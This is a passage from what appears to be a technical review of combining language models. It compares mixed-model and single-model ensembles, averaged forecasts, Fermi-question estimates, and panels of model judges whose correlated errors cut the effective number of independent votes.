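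*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (Fang, Wei and Chen, 2026) compares using a model to merge three drafts from one model with using it to merge one draft from each of three models. The drafting models all had about 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks included HumanEval, which tests programming, and VisEval, which tests writing code that draws charts.

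| Test | Each model alone (Qwen2.5, Phi4, DeepSeek-R1) | Three drafts from the best model to repeat | One draft from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79%, 79%, 81% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| HumanEval | 76%, 82%, 86% | 92.0% | 94.3% |
| VisEval | 59%, 61%, 53% | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| MATH-500 | 73%, 76%, 89% | 89.9% | 84.0% |

Mixing beat repetition by 2.4 points on MMLU, where the models were almost equal, and lost by 5.9 on MATH-500, where DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead. This fits both Li's explanation and Chen's reply. Results from a second pool, of models with about 30 billion parameters, fit less well. Mixing won by 18 points on MATH-500 although the models were unequal, but the repetition baseline was poor. GLM4, the strongest model, scored 76.7% with one answer and only 68.9% after combining three of its own answers.

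Mixing two models of similar accuracy doesn't always beat repeating one of them. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which score 66.4% and 66.2% alone on MMLU. Six Llama drafts gave 71.3%, six Qwen drafts gave 69.0%, and three drafts from each gave 70.7%. Making the answers less correlated may not help much either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between answers fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

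### Choosing one draft instead of merging them

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, suggest that the dispute depends on the last step. A diverse pool may contain one excellent draft, and merging it with worse ones wastes it. They describe the quality of the result with a number s, which is 0 if the system does no better than picking a draft at random and 1 if it always picks the best one:

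quality of result = s × oracle + (1 − s) × average member

Mixing beats the best model when s exceeds

s* = (best member − average member)/(oracle − average member)

In the example with helpers at 60% and independent mistakes, the average member scores 66.7% and the oracle scores 96.8%, so s* is 0.44. The vote scores 74.4%, which corresponds to an s of 0.26, below s*. A judge that recognizes good answers more often might still make the same pool worthwhile.

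Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 open-ended tasks in areas such as coding, ethics and summarizing. Judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good. In some conditions, the judges had also chosen the winning drafts and were partly grading their own choices. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with two other models as judges.

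| Team | Final answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges choose a draft | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for a draft | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges the drafts | 18% | 31% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges choose a draft | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges choose a draft | 93% | 73% |

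The independent judges still preferred the mixed team with a good selector, but by much less. They called every comparison involving the three copies of Opus a tie, which could mean that the drafts were equally good or that the judges missed small differences. The merged answers may have been worse because Sonnet, which wrote them, is a smaller model than Opus. The last row is surprising, since Haiku is much weaker than GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

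They offer their account of the earlier dispute only as a hypothesis, and there is a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues merged drafts both when mixing models and when repeating one, and they found that merging beat having the aggregator choose a draft. The difference between their main comparison and Li's was which model they repeated.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Merging answers can be less accurate than taking a plain vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a two-layer mixture from copies of Llama 3.1 8B and ran it on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. It scored 7.2 points below self-consistency with the same number of tokens (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.8). A small model may be especially bad at merging, though. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) used the larger gpt-oss-120b for both methods, and the mixture averaged 77.7% over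 nine benchmarks, compared with 76.3% for self-consistency. Almost all of that difference came from HumanEval and a test of medical diagnosis, and the scores do not take cost into account.

The proposers use most of the computation and also matter most for quality. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) replaced 70-billion-parameter models with 8-billion-parameter ones in a mixture of five models and four layers. Replacing just one proposer hardly reduced accuracy but also saved hardly any computation.

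In WILC, a system by Fang and colleagues, cheap models take turns improving a draft. A coordinator lists the draft's faults, and the program chooses the model it estimates will be best at fixing them. They report about the same average performance as GPT-5.2, a frontier model, at roughly a seventh of the estimated cost per question. Access to different models was not enough without a good way to choose between them. Choosing the next model at random lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 points, and in six of eight settings the result was worse than when the strongest model revised its own work.

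These results do not settle what frontier models gain from mixing at equal cost. Chen's matched test equalized the number of answers but not their price. Maryanskyy and colleagues also used three drafts per team, but their team with GPT-5.4 cost 2.5 times as much as the one with Haiku.

### Can one model provide the diversity?

Varying the question can also add diversity. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each yes/no question. One model then answered all three, and a vote decided the final answer. An interpretation, unlike a paraphrase, can change what the question means, which may help if the original is ambiguous. They judged 33% of a sample from BoolQ, one of their three datasets, to be ambiguous. For comparison, they also took votes among three models answering the same interpretation.

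| Method | BoolQ | PubMedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original question | 80.4% | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4, vote over three interpretations | 77.9% | 81.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5, vote over three interpretations | 72.6% | 78.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3.5 instruct version, vote over three interpretations | 66.3% | 99.8% | 52.3% |
| Vote of all three models | 77.3% | 92.8% | 68.0% |

Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better than varying the model. They compare each vote with its own best member, and on average interpretation votes scored 1.4 points lower and model votes 3.7 points lower. But on every dataset, the vote of all three models beat two of the three interpretation votes, so a user of interpretation voting would have to know which model to choose. On BoolQ and StrategyQA, asking GPT-4 the original question beat every vote. The three models also came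 from one company and differed widely in strength, which made this a weak test of mixing models.

With Llama models, voting across interpretations appeared to beat the best single interpretation by 11.1 points, but part of this gain cannot be real. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 scored 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% on the three interpretations and 53.8% after the vote. Even picking the correct answer whenever one of the three had it could not have scored above 23.8%, the sum of their scores. The scoring probably treated missing answers differently in the vote.

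Another way to vary one model is to give copies of it different personas, as Choi and colleagues did with Qwen. A persona can change which facts the model uses, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. In Ku's tests on law school admission questions, an expert persona did not improve GPT-5's score. However, that score was already nearly perfect, and each answer came from a single persona rather than a vote among several.

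## Averaging the forecasts and estimates of many models

When answers are numbers, a program can combine them by taking the mean or the median (the middle value), without a vote or another model to merge them. Errors in opposite directions then partly cancel. Researchers have tested this mostly on forecasts, which are probabilities that can be scored against what later happens.

### A crowd of twelve models

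In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 31 yes/no questions from a tournament that ran on the forecasting website Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions covered subjects such as wars, interest rates, literary prizes and space travel. Nobody knew the answers yet, so no model could have learned them in training. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open ones such as Mistral 7B, and a few could search the internet. Each model answered every question three times within 48 hours of the question opening, and the models' combined forecast was the median of all these answers. Schoenegger and colleagues compared it with the median forecast of the tournament's human participants at about the same time. In total, 925 people took part, each answering as many questions as they liked.

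The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, the best of the 12 models | 0.15 |
| Human crowd | 0.19 |
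| Crowd of 12 models | 0.20 |
| Mean of the 12 models' own scores | 0.23 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Coral, the worst of the 12 models | 0.38 |

The crowd of models did significantly better than forecasting 50% for every question, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the human crowd. This does not show that the two crowds were equally good, because a further test ruled out only score differences larger than 0.081, which is more than the model crowd's 0.05 lead over the constant 50% forecast.

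The crowd of models did better than its average member but worse than GPT-4, its best member. GPT-4's lead may be partly luck, since there were only 31 questions and it had not done significantly better than a constant forecast of 50% in an earlier tournament. A user in 2023 therefore could not have been sure which model to trust.

The models also leaned towards "yes". Their mean forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Taking the median cannot remove a bias that most of the models share. Subtracting 12 points from every forecast would have lowered the average Brier score by about 0.12², or 0.015. With only 31 questions, chance could easily shift the share of events that happen by 9 points, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

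In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave even better scores, 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that M models make errors with the same variance σ², and that any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean of their answers is then

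σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the M errors, which contains σ² once for each model and ρσ² once for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of models. The mean error is this sum divided by M, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by M².

With ρ = 0.6 and nine models, the variance of the average is (0.6 + 0.4/9)σ² = 0.644σ². More models could lower it further, but never below 0.6σ². Nine independent models would reach 0.111σ². The nine correlated models therefore reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.644, or about 1.6, independent models would, which is again the effective number of votes.

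| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.53σ² | 0.73σ² | 0.93σ² |
| 9 | 0.11σ² | 0.38σ² | 0.64σ² | 0.91σ² |
| 30 | 0.03σ² | 0.32σ² | 0.61σ² | 0.90σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.90σ² |

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share, which adds a separate term to the expected squared error. In the earlier example, where answers scatter around 110 and the true value is 100, the mean of nine answers with ρ = 0.6 has an expected squared error of 100 (squared bias) + 64 (variance) = 164, compared with 200 for one answer.

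The mean does have one advantage over a majority vote, which can score below every one of its members. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, restate an identity from the 1990s:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean

For example, if two models forecast 60% and 80% for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the squared distance of each forecast from 70%. The mean forecast therefore has a better Brier score than the models' average whenever the models disagree, even if all are badly wrong. A reported gain of this kind follows from arithmetic and is not evidence that the models have different information.

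It is harder for an average to beat the best model in a group than to beat a typical one. If two unbiased models have errors with a correlation of 0.6, their simple average is more accurate than the better model only if the weaker model's typical error (its standard deviation) is less than 23% larger than the better model's. At a correlation of 0.9, it must be less than 5% larger.

### Forecasting systems since 2025

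Models now forecast far better than they did in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares them with people who have exceptional forecasting records. The role of averaging is easiest to see in Metaculus's tournaments, which match ten professional forecasters against bots. Each bot is a program that searches the news and prompts one or more models for a forecast.

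*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares forecasts by bots and professionals in spring 2026. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A negative score means the professionals did better. The leading bots' combined forecast scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, too close to zero to show which side did better.

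Metaculus also varied the size of the team. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2. The comparison is fair to the top bot because Metaculus ranked the bots on a different set of questions. However, the gain is only about 2.5 points, and the confidence interval for the main ten-bot team extends 3.6 points either way. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the same pattern in the next tournament, where the top ten bots scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08.

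Those single bots were often ensembles already. Each of Metaculus's in-house bots combines five forecasts from one model, and the spring winner combined several runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, found that the mean or median of ten forecasts from the system clearly beat a single forecast picked at random, which had a Brier score of 0.118. Combining runs helps here because one system's forecasts vary from run to run.

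Adding other models often brings no further gain. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the best of four models had a Brier score of 0.217 (lower is better), compared with 0.219 for the mean of all four and 0.215 for the median. A prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, scored 0.176. Mixing the market price with the models' mean did slightly worse than the price alone, even when the price had 80% of the weight. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where people and 20 models assessed business ventures, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone beat every ensemble tested, including one that combined the top three models.

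#### Choosing members for their differences

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. On 113 Metaculus questions, the best division took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. Grok was only the third most accurate model alone, but without it the best division scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other.

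The experiment allowed at most three forecasts per model, so no team could consist of five forecasts from the best model. In a separate test with freely chosen weights, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. This supports the argument for teams whose members differ, but Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mixtures using the same questions they scored them on, and they give no confidence intervals.

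#### Learning the weights from past questions

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could match the strongest one without using its forecast. They formed 1,121 such pairs from 70 forecasters on ForecastBench. The plain mean of the two forecasts was at least as good as both individual forecasts in 66% of the pairs, but it matched the strongest forecaster in only 6%. Using weights fitted to other questions raised these shares to 96% and 28%.

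The fitted weights do not have to add up to 1, so they can also correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. For example, weights of 0.4 each turn forecasts of 60% and 80% into 56%, while the plain mean is 70%. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single models in a similar way does not generally explain the gains. In 11 of their 16 groups of forecasters, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched the strongest one, but they identified these pairs from the test results, which a user would not have. Teams of three matched the strongest forecaster in 12 groups, and teams of four or five did so in 11.

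In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), the mean and median of fifteen models' forecasts both did worse than always saying 50%. The models, which had no internet access, forecast 94 events that were decided after their training data ended. The mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better). A formula with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave nine of the models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a correlation of 0.48), but hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08).

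Douven interprets this as a gain from diversity, but a score of 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A much simpler formula, based on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243, and its output always lies between 27% and 73%. Much of the improvement may come from avoiding confident mistakes, but some of it reflects information in the models' differences. Given a true and a false statement, the mean forecast gave the true one the higher probability only half the time, while the fitted formula did so 63% of the time.

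### Fermi questions

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which makes shared errors easy to measure. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 of these questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, most of which had fewer than 15 billion. Teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model answered independently, producing 2.5 million answers.

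Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten. If the true value is 1 million, an estimate of 10 million has an error of +1 and an estimate of 100,000 has an error of −1. They averaged on the same scale, so these two errors cancel exactly. They then split each error into three parts:

- the model's overall bias, μ, which is its average error over all questions
- the model's further average error on that particular question
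- the remainder, which differs from one sample to the next

If the second part has a variance of A over the questions, and the third has an average variance of B, the mean of N samples has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as the team grows.

The samples were independent in the way averaging requires. Once the model's average error on the question in the same run was subtracted, two teammates' remaining errors had a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Subtracting only the average over all runs left correlations of up to 0.65, because some models' runs used different versions of the prompt and teammates always shared a run. Either way, the remaining errors were a small part of the total, since A made up 91% of the variance in the median model. If a model's typical estimate is 100 times too high, thirty independent samples will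 mostly be about 100 times too high.

A team of thirty copies of the same model was worth only 1.1 independent answers. Across the 15 models, the team's average error was lower than a single copy's by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been equally far from the truth but scattered evenly on both sides of it, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models made their answers about four times as spread out but changed the error of a ten-member team by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within teams of five by 93% but didn't make the copies much more accurate, because the error in the average answer to each question remained.

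#### Different models with the same errors

Using a different model helps only if its average error on a question is different. Across pairs of models, these average errors had a correlation of 0.83, partly because every model tended to overestimate quantities below about 2 million and underestimate those above it. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and leaving them out changed little.

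All 15 models also overestimated on average, although for five of them the bias could be due to chance. Pooling the models did not reduce the bias (the reduction factor was 1.00). If the biases had been independent, pooling would have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9.

A team of five different models with similar accuracy still had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of just one of those models had on average. It did not clearly beat the team of copies of its best member, though, and none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried significantly beat a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation between the members' errors made little difference, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' results on quality and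 diversity.

All the models in this study are fairly small, and they answered with reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Frontier models that reason at length may make different or fewer errors.

### When averaging helps

The twelve-model crowd's success and the Fermi teams' failure are compatible, partly because the two studies used different baselines. Schoenegger and colleagues compared their crowd with people and with a constant forecast of 50%. The models could match the human crowd without their errors cancelling, as long as the remaining error was about as large as the people's. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared their teams with a single copy and with an ideal in which the errors do cancel.

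The two results look more alike when each mixture is compared with its average member. The crowd of twelve models reduced the Brier score by about 12%, and mixing models on Fermi questions reduced the error by about 6%. These are different measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Neither mixture clearly beat its best member.

Shared errors can be much larger in estimates than in forecasts. A forecast has to lie between 0% and 100%, so a shared bias of 12 percentage points adds only 0.015 to the Brier score. An estimate has no such limits, and if every model's estimate is a thousand times too high, their average will be too. The median also protects a mixed group from one poor model, such as Coral, but it can't do this for thirty copies of the same model because none is better than the others.

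Averaging helps most when single answers scatter widely around the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič found one large gain from repetition, on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b had 21.7% less error than one. These questions also had the lowest share of variance due to errors common to all samples. Combining different models works best when they are similarly accurate and err in different directions. Giving them different evidence may help, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites work in which this prevented herding.

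A record of past questions also helps, because it shows which models are weak and in which direction they are biased. But it cannot correct every shared error. A correction that Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted to Fermi questions with known answers removed the overall bias but left the errors on particular questions almost unchanged. An estimate of 1 million can be too high for one question and too low for another, and a correction based only on the estimate treats both the same way.

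## Nine models as judges, and why their errors coincide

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. People cannot read everything that language models write, so developers often use other models as judges, which are cheaper and faster than people. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) list the main uses of these judges: grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying rewards during training and monitoring models in use.

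A single judge has its own bias, so researchers often let several judges vote. For example, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models act safely when they use software tools. It used a panel of judge models to label each response by majority vote, and checked labels against human annotations. Without such a check, agreement among judges could mean that they are all right or that they all make the same mistake.

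### The 2024 case for panels

In early 2024, the usual judge was GPT-4 alone. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected that GPT-4 was expensive and that judges tend to prefer their own answers. They replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the main test, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The final verdict was decided by majority vote.

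To measure how well the verdicts matched human ones, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
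| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost seven to eight times less. However, GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, and telling it not to overthink raised the score from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA it scored below Haiku, one of its members.

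A panel of three also prevents a model from deciding the verdict on its own answers alone. On one set of questions that take several searches to answer, each model received its most generous score when it judged itself.

### Nine judges and 100 people

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a larger panel on natural language inference. In this task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", "A man is holding an instrument" follows from it, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" is neutral.

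Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use these three labels. The third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. Each test used 1,000 items, drawn equally from the thirds with low, moderate and high human disagreement.

The nine judges came from seven companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI, their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

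### The effective number of votes

Kohli recorded a 1 for each item that a judge got wrong and a 0 for each item it got right, then calculated the correlation φ (phi) between every two judges' records. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, the share of items that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent judges would have. Two independent judges that each err on 32% of items would both be wrong on 10.2% of them. On MNLI, the mean correlation over the 36 pairs was 0.391, which raises the overlap to 18.7%.

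As with averaged forecasts, the mean of k judges' errors has variance σ²[φ + (1 − φ)/k], where σ² is the variance of one judge's errors. The mean of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges are equivalent to n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The first five judges already provide 1.95 votes, and the other four add only 0.23. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation (φ = 0.391) would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or 2.56 votes. Halving the correlation would help much more than adding judges, since nine judges would then be equivalent to about 3.5 votes.

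The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, although the actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method without this assumption gave 2.16. Both results measure how much the share of mistaken judges varies between items, which does not directly give the accuracy of a vote.

Changing the wording of the instructions, reversing the order of labels or raising the temperature hardly affected the result, with the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered this to 1.94 votes and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Similarly, Althoubi found that a single model's wrong answers matched each other more often when it reasoned.

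### The panel against its best judge

To estimate how well independent judges would perform, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label, for each correct label and level of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated the nine judges voting independently at those rates. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
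|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The panel matched its best judge on MNLI and did worse on the other three tests. On MNLI, it beat the judges' average accuracy of 67.5% by 4.5 points.

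Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used for the comparison, which slightly favors that judge. A user might also have picked the wrong judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, 3.7 points below the panel.

The shortfall is harder to interpret because some items are more difficult than others for every judge, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. The simulation accounts for this with only three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may be hard for models. When Kohli used ten levels, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset, and a better measure might explain more.

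As Kohli argues, the choice of baseline explains why the 2024 study reached different conclusions. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their main comparison was with GPT-4, which was not on the panel. Relative to its own best member, the 2024 panel did about as well as Kohli's did on MNLI. The earlier task was also different, because the judges had a reference answer to compare with. Kohli's results do not contradict the earlier findings on cost and self-preference.

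### Unanimous verdicts

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was correct 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore informative, but much less so than it would be with independent judges. Unanimous labels were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with only about 0.02% in the simulation of independent judges.

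All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, a co-failure rate of 5.1%. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on less than one item. The most common wrong label was "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 items, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items, which suggests that the judges share a bias. But 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's label, so some of these verdicts are minority opinions rather than clear mistakes.

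Ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people. The correct label is whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most people make is counted as correct instead of as a shared error. Kohli also simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item. Real annotators' mistakes might be more or less correlated than those in the simulated panels.

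### Weighting the judges

A weighted vote could give more influence to better or more independent judges. Kohli tried three methods:

- Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the correct labels.
- Accuracy weighting gives each judge a weight equal to its accuracy on other items with known labels.
- Correlation weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of the others, again using known labels.

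| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene can overrate judges that make the same mistakes, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Correlation weighting closed about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

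Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy could hardly have made a difference. On MNLI, the weights would range from about 0.64 to 0.72, so even the five weakest judges together would outweigh the four strongest (3.3 to 2.8). The weights could therefore change the verdict only when the vote was tied, which happened on 11 of 1,000 items.

Choosing the best judge would have closed between a third and almost half of the shortfall on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench, though like accuracy weighting, this requires some items with known labels. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting can get around the correlation.

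### Adding 23 more judges

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the test with 32 judges on the same three tasks. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, no more than the panel of nine.

They argue that this measure discards information when people disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, it counts the second and third labels equally as errors. They therefore also compared the spread of the judges' votes with that of the 100 human labels. The 32 judges matched it about as closely as a random sample of 2.3 people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Another measure, which counts how many different directions the judges' errors take, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. The number of effective votes depends on what the panel is for, but it is far below 32 by every measure.

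The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with weaker judges whose errors were less similar. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Some of this gain may be luck, because they searched thousands of possible panels and scored them on the same items.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Nine Judges* covers only nine models, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350. The larger study uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

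On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still matched 42.3% of the time.

Shared origins explain why some pairs of models make nearly identical errors. Meta built one of its Llama vision models on an earlier text model, and the two chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87%, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two are related.

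They then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair go with more matches:

| Feature of the pair | Change on Hugging Face | Change on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row is the sum of the separate effects of each model's accuracy and the extra effect when both are accurate. On Helm, this implies that two accurate models from different companies would agree on about 74% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 60% for an average pair. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore make more similar mistakes.

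Kohli's results fit this pattern. Pairs of judges from the same company had a mean correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

#### Possible causes

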